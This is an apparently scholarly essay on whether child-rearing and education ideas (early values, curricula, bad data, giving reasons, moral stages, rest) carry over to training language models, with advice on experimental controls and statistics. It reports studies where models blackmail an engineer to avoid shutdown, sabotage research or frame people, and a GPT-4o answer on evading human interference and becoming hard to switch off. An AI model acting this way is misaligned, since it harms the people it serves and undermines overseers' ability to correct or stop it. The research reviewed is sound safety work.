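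The size of the advantage is also uncertain. In smaller models, with 1.7 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens, it was only about 4 points on the dilemmas. Minder and colleagues conclude that the benefit grows with scale, but two model sizes without repeated runs are weak evidence of a trend.

To test how deep the values went, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. Averaged over five articles, the early model still cited the missing article 21% as often as it normally would, while the model without comments never did. So the assistant had kept something from pretraining that post-training did not teach it. But the early model's advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when post-training used the same style of answer as the comments, and we would hardly call a child's values deep if they showed only when later teachers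 sounded like the parents.

Minder and colleagues also trained the finished models further on chemistry. Every model's values weakened, though the models given early comments kept their lead. Direct harmful requests succeeded 20% to 60% of the time, up from about 2%, and early comments gave no clear protection against them. Mixing in 5% of the old safety examples, the usual remedy for catastrophic forgetting, largely reversed the damage.

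A large study of stories and articles about AI found less reason to start early. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights and asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. For each of 2,671 scenarios, they generated around 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose well. These documents made up about 1% of the training text and reduced misaligned choices on those scenarios from 45% to 9% before post-training. On a separate set of scenarios without such documents, misaligned choices fell from 40% to 6%.

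Tice and colleagues then varied the timing. After identical post-training, a model that had seen the documents throughout training chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time. A model that had seen them only in the last 1% of training, and had seen about a tenth as much of this text, did so 15.2% of the time. Each method had only one training run, so the 2-point difference could be noise. Even if it is real, training on the documents only at the end gave most of the benefit.

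Late material may have done so well here and so badly on Minder and colleagues' dilemmas because late training is enough when the material resembles the test. The documents in this study showed AIs facing much the same choices as those in the questions, whereas the comments in theirs were about ordinary web pages. That would also explain why late comments were enough against jailbreaks, which the safety examples in post-training directly address. But this is a guess, since the studies differ in many other ways. An experiment that used both kinds of text at both times would be more convincing.

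Sam and colleagues tested starting points between the two extremes. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, at first using only text rated safe. After 0%, 20% or 60% of the run, they added harmful documents rewritten to explain the danger, and examples of refusing harmful requests. Some versions also put a warning tag in harmful text. When answers were generated in the ordinary way, the models given this material from 20% or 60% were generally the safest. After further fine-tuning on mathematics, 20% was best. Starting at 0% worked best only with a search method that uses the tag to discard dangerous continuations.

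The models that started earlier were also trained on more safety material, which makes the effect of timing harder to isolate. But the model with the most material wasn't the safest under ordinary generation, so quantity alone can't explain the results. Sam and colleagues also note that people often learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars and tragedies, which is a reason to delay difficult moral material. Aydin and colleagues use the same comparison with human learning to argue for teaching values from the first token. The analogy with childhood is compatible with either schedule, so it can't show which is better.

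None of these experiments tested the staged part of the argument by teaching simple values before complex ones. As the section on curricula described, sorting ordinary text from easy to hard has done little for large models, and there is no strong reason to expect more from sorting moral lessons. Minder and colleagues did find support for another of Aydin and colleagues' ideas, the use of the first-person "I". In the smaller models, third-person comments left answers about the constitution close to those of a model trained without comments. First-person comments may have worked better because they look more like the assistant's own answers, which the test measures.

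### Bad influences

Most parents try to keep harmful influences away from young children, and developers likewise filter toxic text out of pretraining data. Some of that text may be useful, however. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with about a billion weights on a clean collection of web pages plus increasing amounts of 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of clean text the same each time and then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. These are toxicity scores out of 100 on one set of prompts:

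| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The toxic text made the uncorrected model worse, as expected, but every correction then worked better. Steering had the largest effect. It involves finding the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the activity the other way as the model writes.

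Li and colleagues explain the result geometrically. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with a length of 1, they measure its entanglement by its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

An entanglement of 0 means a concept has its own direction, and 1 means it shares one completely. In a tiny network with 12 patterns to represent in four dimensions, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell sharply as it became more common in the data. If toxicity behaves the same way, suppressing it does less damage to everything else in a model trained on more of it. The results from the larger models fit this account. Toxicity was easier to detect from the internal activity of a model trained with toxic text. With weak steering, that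 model was both less toxic and better at predicting ordinary text than the clean model was with strong steering.

With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text in the training data rose to 10%, but increased at higher shares. The models were also small, and toxicity is easier to recognise in a sentence than dishonesty or a desire for power.

Other studies found similar effects. Of the models Sam and colleagues trained, those given only safe text throughout pretraining were the least safe before post-training. Tice and colleagues added documents about misaligned AIs to one model's pretraining data, and after post-training it chose fewer misaligned actions than a model trained on ordinary text. In the same study, though, filtering out most discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices before post-training from 45% to 31%.

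A theory of upbringing would have fit either result, since people say both that sheltered children cope badly with temptation and that bad company corrupts the young. The geometric explanation is more useful because it predicts that corrections will work best on concepts the network represents separately, and engineers can check this before they choose the data.

### Rules, examples and reasons

Parents often explain a rule in the hope that a child will apply it to cases they never mentioned. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known test of this idea in a language model. Anthropic had found that its models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI working for a company learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which the AI can use for blackmail. Other scenarios tempted the model to sabotage a competitor's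 research or frame someone for a crime. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time.

Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation, but this reduced the rate of misaligned actions only to 15%. They then generated new answers with an added instruction to think carefully about the model's role, admit uncertainty and oppose deception. They deleted the instruction before training and trained the model only on the answers, which discussed its values and obligations much more openly. With the best instruction, the rate fell to about 3%, and expanding this dataset from about 30 million tokens to 85 million lowered it to about 1%.

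Training on another dataset of just 3 million tokens worked equally well. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The assistant was never in danger itself and had no tools to misuse, so the material looked very different from the test. This makes the result more impressive, because a model can do well on familiar dilemmas without improving elsewhere. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour than those trained on the test-like scenarios.

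The experiment doesn't establish that the model learned from the reasons, as a child might, because the answers also differed in other ways. The best instruction also told the model to follow established rules and leave final decisions to people, values that bear directly on blackmail and sabotage. The answers it produced may therefore have shown better conduct as well as better explanations.

A further test of the advice data suggests that the quality of the answers matters. The researchers had Claude draft each answer, then reread it beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite it to fit more closely. Without the rewriting, the rate of misaligned actions rose from about 1% to 19%. The drafts were already advice about ethical problems, and Claude had been told to follow the constitution when writing them, so they presumably contained plenty of reasons. If so, including reasons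 isn't enough, and it also matters how good they are or how well the whole answer fits the values.

A cleaner control would keep the dilemmas and final decisions the same and change only the explanation. The same model could write and revise three answers of equal length for each dilemma. One would give the reasons for the decision, another practical detail about carrying it out, and the third ethical reasons taken from an unrelated case. Judges unaware of the purpose would rate the first two, and the researchers would keep only pairs that were equally clear and helpful. If the models trained on practical detail did as well as those trained on reasons, the benefit would come from better answers in general. If the unrelated reasons worked too, the model would be responding to ethical-sounding language.

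Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original misbehaviour to a gap in safety training, an explanation that doesn't involve moral development. Nearly all of Claude's earlier safety training took place in ordinary chat, without tools. In their account, when the model faced a dilemma as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. It treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued as an AI in such a story might.

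Several results are consistent with the idea that the model needed wider coverage and better examples of how an AI behaves. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on fictional stories about admirable AIs reduced misaligned actions, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger set of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding unused tools to ordinary safety exercises also helped somewhat.

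Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, come closer to isolating the effect of reasons. They train a model on documents that discuss its intended values before fine-tuning it on examples of the right behaviour. In a demonstration, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

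The examples alone were ambiguous, and the explanation determined how the model extended them to new cases. This is an advantage of giving reasons, and parents hope for a similar effect when they give reasons to their children. But the method worked with whichever explanation the researchers chose, so the model didn't need to find the reason wise or be mature enough to understand it.

Li and colleagues also compared three versions of the same five safety rules. One stated them plainly, one explained the values behind them, and one added detailed subrules. The last two were the same length, and all three versions had the same amount of training text. Both longer versions reduced misaligned actions compared with the plain rules. The explanations had a clearer advantage in reducing how often the model reinterpreted a safety rule to justify doing harm. In one model, the rate was 20% with plain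 rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In another, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

So giving reasons can help in a way that extra length doesn't, at least for this fault. The explanations and subrules may still differ in quality, since a good explanation may tell a model more about a rule's purpose than subrules of the same length. The comparison also suggests that detailed rules are a stronger alternative than advocates of upbringing tend to assume.

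### Moral stages

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg proposed that moral reasoning develops through six stages. People at the first two think about punishment and their own interests, those at the next two think about other people's expectations and the rules of society, and those at the last two appeal to abstract principles. In Kohlberg's best-known test, people say whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug he can't afford that might save his dying wife. Kohlberg's method scores the reasons they give, and someone can defend either answer at a low stage or a high one.

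Language models sound very advanced on this scale. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave six dilemmas to 13 models and had another language model assign a stage to each of more than 600 answers. That model placed 86% of the answers at Stage 5 or 6, compared with roughly 20% for people, who most often reason at Stage 4. Size made little difference, and even the smallest model, with 8 billion weights, averaged 5.17.

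Kasat and colleagues think the models have picked up the language of mature moral judgement without the development that leads to it in people. They call this "moral ventriloquism". Part of their evidence is that some models, most of all three medium-sized ones, gave high-stage reasons for choices that seemed to belong to a lower stage. However, reasons and choices were strongly associated across all the models, so the mismatch isn't a general feature of language models. It's also doubtful that a choice alone can be assigned a stage, because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons.

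They also found that each model stayed at nearly the same stage in every dilemma, which they take too readily as a sign that it wasn't really considering the problem. When almost all the answers fall into two neighbouring stages, the scores have little room to vary, and two Stage 5 answers can still differ greatly in content. Tests of finished models also can't show what the models went through in training. The study does show that models can easily produce high-stage language, which makes it poor evidence of good judgement. Written reasons can also mislead in other ways, as Google's accidental penalty on a model's reasoning showed.

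This is a problem for attempts to raise a model through Kohlberg's stages. In *Developmental Support Approach to AI's Autonomous Growth*, Endo (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer moral dilemmas. The model then read a description of the six stages, graded its own answers, and wrote the answers it would give at a higher stage. Endo fine-tuned it on the improved answers and trained it to prefer them to the originals. A language model then judged that the trained version had reached Stage 6, and developmental psychologists looked over the results.

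The procedure prompts for a higher-stage answer and trains the model on it directly, rather than taking the model through the stages one by one as the theory describes. The test also uses the same scale as the training, and a model that has practised writing Stage 6 answers will naturally write more of them. Kasat and colleagues found GPT-4o, among other models, near the top without any such training.

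In a different kind of prompt, Endo told the model to put its own survival above everything else and asked how to get rid of human interference. The original GPT-4o suggested controlling information about itself and acting in secret. The trained version suggested sharing knowledge and building cooperative relationships, so that "my existence is perceived as natural and indispensable". This answer is much more considerate in tone, but the plan would still make the model hard to switch off.

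## How to test a borrowed idea

People who argue for borrowing a method from education usually reason that pupils and networks are alike in some ways, so a method that works for pupils will probably work for networks. Philosophers call this an argument from analogy and have long discussed when to accept one.

### When an analogy deserves belief

The philosopher Mary Hesse (1966) set out an analogy as a table with one column for the familiar case and one for the new case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) combines this table with terms that go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities and the negative analogy of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the familiar case that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the new one, and the prediction comes from there.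 The analogy behind curricula might look like this:

| | Pupil | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Improves with practice on examples | Improves with practice on examples |
| Positive | Tends to master easy problems first | Tends to master easy problems first |
| Negative | Loses heart if early work is too hard | Has no morale to lose |
| Negative | Can recall a past lesson as an event | Keeps only the changes to its weights |
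| Neutral | Needs some easy skills to learn hard ones | Unknown until someone examines the task |
| Prediction | Learns better from easy-first lessons | May learn better from easy-first lessons |

The number of similarities between two things doesn't show whether to believe a prediction based on them. Peter Achinstein gave an absurd example in 1964. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as", applied to lines. For instance, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of the same length do.

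Hesse therefore required a causal link between the shared features and the predicted one in the familiar case. Paul Bartha (2010) relaxed this requirement because mathematicians often reason well by analogy where there are no causes. He asked for a clear connection between the shared and predicted features in the familiar case, and some grounds for thinking the same connection could hold in the new case.

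An advocate of curricula must then explain why easy lessons help pupils. If early success keeps pupils willing to work, the benefit depends on morale, which a network lacks, so the analogy fails however many other similarities there are. If easy lessons teach skills that hard ones require, easy examples could help a network too, as they did in the parity problem.

One defence of these analogies is that nobody meant them as evidence. Researchers can get ideas from anywhere, and coming from a nursery school doesn't make an idea worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings of "plausible": having some support, and being worth investigating. Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he suggested that it might attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between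 the 12 properties and attraction to pointed metal, and he ended with "Let the experiment be made."

The defence is sound, but someone who uses a theory only as a source of ideas can't then count a successful method as support for the theory, or cite the theory to make up for a weak experiment. Analogies also influence which ideas people try. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and looked for harmonics in the light atoms gave off, but it was quantum mechanics that later explained the frequencies. An engineer who thinks of training as schooling may similarly try a dozen ways of ordering examples from easy to hard before trying a random order.

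### From analogy to experiment

The three conditions for a sound borrowing (a true source claim, a good mapping and the predicted target effect) lead to a procedure:

1. Find out how large the effect is in people, which people show it, and what the researchers compared it with.
2. Name the mechanism that produces the effect, and check whether the network has it.
3. Predict how the trained model will change, and name a condition under which the change should disappear.
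4. List the other possible explanations for a gain, and choose a control for each.
5. Fix the main measure, the number of runs and the analysis before training starts.
6. If the effect survives, repeat the experiment with a larger model and more data.

Reading about the effect in humans and its mechanism takes almost no effort compared with a training run, and would have been enough to rule out learning styles.

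It is easy to leave out the condition under which the effect should disappear, but testing it is important for showing whether the theory explains the result. A higher score alone fits many explanations, because many changes to training can raise a score. For example, an automatic curriculum should stop working when it can no longer tell the examples in a batch apart, but the one Weber and colleagues tested kept its full benefit.

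Repeating the experiment at a larger scale matters because benefits often shrink as models grow, as Elgaar and Amiri found with sorted text.

### What each control rules out

Comparing easy-first training with a random-order control that uses the same pacing function shows whether a gain comes from the order of the examples or only from the changing size of the dataset. In Wu and colleagues' standard runs, easy-first training did no better than this control.

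Reversing the order tests whether a gain comes only from grouping similar examples, which is probably the case if both directions beat a shuffle by the same amount. The reversed run also shows whether order affects what the network learns first. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, hard-first networks learned hard images sooner, though their final accuracy was about the same.

Tuning the optimizer separately for each method, with the same number of attempts, rules out a hidden change in the learning rate. But even a tuned optimizer's running averages include gradients from earlier material. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a review of how training history affects a network, observes that curriculum experiments rarely separate the effect of these averages from the effect of the order. It proposes changing the curriculum while freezing the optimizer's state, and changing the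 optimizer's state while keeping the curriculum fixed.

If each method gets equal computation, none can do better just because it had more. The total must include the computation used to score difficulty, which can be surprisingly large. In the study of staged difficulty, Li and colleagues had the starting model answer each of 7,473 problems 32 times. That makes 239,136 answers, four times as many as a full pass of training with eight attempts per problem. Several experiments can share the same scores, which reduces the computation per experiment, but someone training a single model has to count all of it.

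Testing without help matters when a model was trained with hints or other scaffolding. Otherwise, the help itself may have produced the higher score, or the model may have learned to follow hints without learning to solve the problems.

### Separating order from variety

A curriculum can also expose a learner to a greater variety of tasks. Liu and David (2026), in *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments*, tried to separate this from the effect of order. Their agent drove a fire engine across a grid of 64 tiles, from one corner to the opposite one, and had to avoid burning tiles. They started from one hard map, and their software generated easier variants of it. They measured difficulty by

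$$c = 1 - \frac{P_E}{P}$$

where $P$ is the number of routes that go only right and down, and $P_E$ is the number of those that avoid the fire. On a smaller grid with 20 such routes, a map that leaves 10 of them open has a difficulty of 0.5.

An agent that trained only on the hard map for 300,000 steps never reached the goal in the test. An agent that spent 50,000 steps on each of six maps, from the easiest variant to the hard map itself, reached it every time. Either the order or the variety of maps could explain this. Liu and David therefore generated 30 random sequences of six maps and trained an agent on each one. They also sorted the maps in each sequence from easy to hard and trained agents on those. These are the success rates on the hard map:

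| Steps per map | Random sequences | Same sequences, sorted | Generated curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 13% | 100% |
| 50,000 | 47% | 43% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 63% | 100% |

Sorting the random sequences changed the success rate by no more than the equivalent of about one agent in 30, and did not always raise it. So the order made practically no difference on these maps, at least with this measure of difficulty. The measure also has problems, since one map with a middling score of 0.48 was too hard for an agent trained only on that map.

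Liu and David conclude that the structure of the generated curriculum matters, not just the exposure to several maps. But that structure includes both the choice of maps and their order, and the generated maps were all variants of the test map. Liu and David didn't try these maps in a shuffled order. A good control would shuffle the first five maps and keep the hard map last, so that every agent still finished on the test map. If those agents also succeeded every time, the choice of maps would explain the result.

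The agent that trained only on the hard map may also have been at a disadvantage because it explored less. The software restarted random exploration each time an agent moved to a new map, so agents with six maps had six periods of heavy exploration, while the agent with one map apparently had only one. Restarting that agent's exploration five times would show how much the extra exploration contributed.

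### Luck and the number of runs

Even good controls can't protect researchers who try many versions of their own method and report the best. Suppose that 180 pacing functions all have no effect, and that accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. An average of three runs has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{3}$. The highest of 180 such averages will typically be about 2.7 of these above the true mean, so the apparent gain is

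$$2.7 \times \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 1.6\,\sigma$$

If $\sigma$ is half a percentage point, the best of these useless settings will seem to add 0.8 points. Choosing the winner on a separate set of questions doesn't solve the problem, because a network that was lucky in training will tend to do well on both sets. Researchers can give the baseline the same number of chances, as Wu and colleagues did. Or they can retrain with the winning setting from new random starting points and report only the new runs, in which a useless setting has an expected gain of zero.

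Too few runs can also leave a real effect in doubt. Li and colleagues' staged method had an average accuracy of 0.6591 ± 0.0077, compared with 0.6449 ± 0.0024 for the fixed medium range, with three runs of each. The ± figures are standard deviations. Welch's test, which allows the two groups to vary by different amounts, divides the difference by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{0.6591 - 0.6449}{\sqrt{(0.0077^2 + 0.0024^2)/3}} \approx 3.0$$

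The value that $t$ must reach depends on the degrees of freedom, a measure of how well the runs reveal their own variability:

$$\nu = \frac{(0.0077^2 + 0.0024^2)^2}{(0.0077^4 + 0.0024^4)/2} \approx 2.4$$

With so few degrees of freedom, $t$ has to be about 3.7 to reach the 5% level, so the result is not significant. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.3 to 3.1 percentage points.

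Both methods used the same three random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run), so the runs can also be compared in pairs. The gains were 0.99, 1.13 and 2.12 points, which gives a $t$ of 4.0 on two degrees of freedom, still short of the required 4.3. The staged method may still work, and a fourth run of each method would be enough to reach the 5% level in Welch's test if the averages and standard deviations stayed the same. But researchers should choose the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until a result becomes significant produces more false positives.

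*Path to Prior-Data Fitted Relational Models via Learned Latent Multi-table Representations* (2026) reports such comparisons well. It describes five runs of every configuration and divides each important difference by its standard error. A ratio above 2.3 is significant at roughly the 5% level, and the paper identifies two comparisons that fell short, at 1.7 and 0.3.

A $t$ test also assumes that results roughly follow a bell curve, which can be badly wrong. In *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026), two of four ordinary GRPO runs collapsed to 7.7% accuracy and the other two reached 43% to 47%, so no run was close to the average of 26.4%. Two curriculum methods run from the same starting points never fell below 19.2% and 25.1%, respectively. Their main benefit may therefore have been preventing collapse rather than teaching the model more, a difference visible only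 in the individual runs.

### Should a model rest between lessons?

Suppose someone proposes letting a model rest between lessons because rest helps people remember. The evidence about people is reasonably good, but the effect is small. *Should we all just take 10?* (Parra, Zhang and Radvansky, 2026) pooled 142 effects from 51 studies in which people learned something and then either rested quietly, usually for about 10 minutes, or did another task. Rest improved later memory by 0.34 standard deviations on average. The benefit was 1.18 for patients with amnesia and 0.57 for healthy older adults, but only 0.20 for younger and middle-aged adults. In studies where everyone did a distracting task between the rest period and the test, the benefit for this last group fell to 0.07, which was not statistically significant.

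Humiston, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Resting States and Memory Consolidation*, fixed their analysis in advance and tried to repeat their own laboratory's positive result. The new effect wasn't significant, although a pooled analysis of 10 similar studies found an effect of 0.38. Sleep has been studied for longer. Newbury, Crowley and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep Deprivation and Memory*, found that losing a night's sleep after learning reduced memory by 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.62 for losing it before learning. The larger effect is less relevant here because it concerns how well a tired person takes in new material, and networks don't get tired.

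The leading explanation for why rest helps people learn is that the resting brain reactivates new memories, which stabilizes them. A paused network doesn't reactivate anything, and training resumes exactly where it stopped, so a pause should have no effect.

The proposal can survive if "rest" means a period in which the model trains on old material again. But this is replay, and it adds computation. A test would need at least four versions:

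| Version | During each new lesson | Between lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | New material | Nothing |
| Rest | New material | 1,000 steps on old material |
| Mixed | New material, with 1,000 steps on old material spread through it | Nothing |
| Extra practice | New material | 1,000 more steps on the new material |

The last three versions use the same amount of computation. If the rest version retains more of the old lessons than the extra-practice version, replay helps. Only a lead over the mixed version would show that a separate period helps, and the separate period is the only part of the proposal that still resembles rest. Any protection against forgetting should disappear when the lessons don't conflict, because there is no forgetting to prevent.

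Evidence suggests that replay would pass this test, while the separate period might not. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained on six tasks in sequence kept 84.9% of what it had learned from the first task with replay of earlier tasks, compared with 16.7% without. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) describes a way to replay old material in idle parts of a network while the rest keeps working, so replay doesn't require a separate period.

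*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "sleep" phase in which a model gains new weights, transfers knowledge into them and then "dreams" by training on text it has written. On one set of competition problems, a model with 8 billion weights scored 79.2% after the transfer, compared with 76.6% for a similar method without sleep. Adding new weights to that method raised its score to 77.9%, which closed half of the gap. On two other sets, adding weights closed half and four fifths of the gap.

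Removing the dreaming phase had a much larger effect on a test of new facts, lowering the score from 48.9% to 35.7%. But SEAL, an earlier method that also trains a model on text it has written, scored 46.7% without a phase called sleep, so most of the benefit probably came from the generated text.

In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026), sleep means going over recent text several more times before it leaves the model's working memory. Accuracy on a difficult puzzle rose from about 10% with no extra passes to more than 30% with three or four. The paper attributes the gain to the extra computation, which is reasonable, but an ordinary model might also improve if it could use that computation in another way.

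*Discovery by Dreaming* (2026) argues more broadly that much of this work uses "sleep" as a label for a phase of training and measures only whether the model forgets less. A more demanding test is whether the model gets better at an old task than it was when it first learned it. Preventing forgetting can't produce that improvement, but extra practice can, so the test would still need the mixed version as a control.

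### Missing studies, unknown rivals and large models

The procedure starts with published effects in people, which may be too large because studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. Newbury and colleagues found signs of this bias, as did Parra and colleagues for patients with amnesia. Parra and colleagues found none for younger and middle-aged adults, but the estimated benefit of rest still fell by 0.03 with each year of publication. Statistical tests can reveal a suspicious pattern but can't recover the missing studies. Machine learning probably has the same problem, since a team that tries a curriculum and sees no gain has little reason to write it up. Committing to an analysis in advance makes the new experiment more trustworthy but doesn't correct the literature that inspired it.

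Controls also can't rule out explanations that nobody has thought of. When Bengio and colleagues tested curricula in 2009, they could not have controlled for how the Adam optimizer responds to growing gradients, because Adam didn't appear until 2014.

The hardest limit is computing power. Testing five versions of a method with four runs each takes 20 training runs, before any tuning. That is manageable for a small model, but most researchers can't do it with a large one. Elgaar and Amiri had enough computing power to test only two of their four data orders at 1 billion weights. A sensible compromise is to run every control at several small sizes, then train only the proposed method and its strongest rival at the largest feasible size. This can show whether the benefit grows or shrinks over the sizes tested, but a model a hundred times larger may still behave differently.
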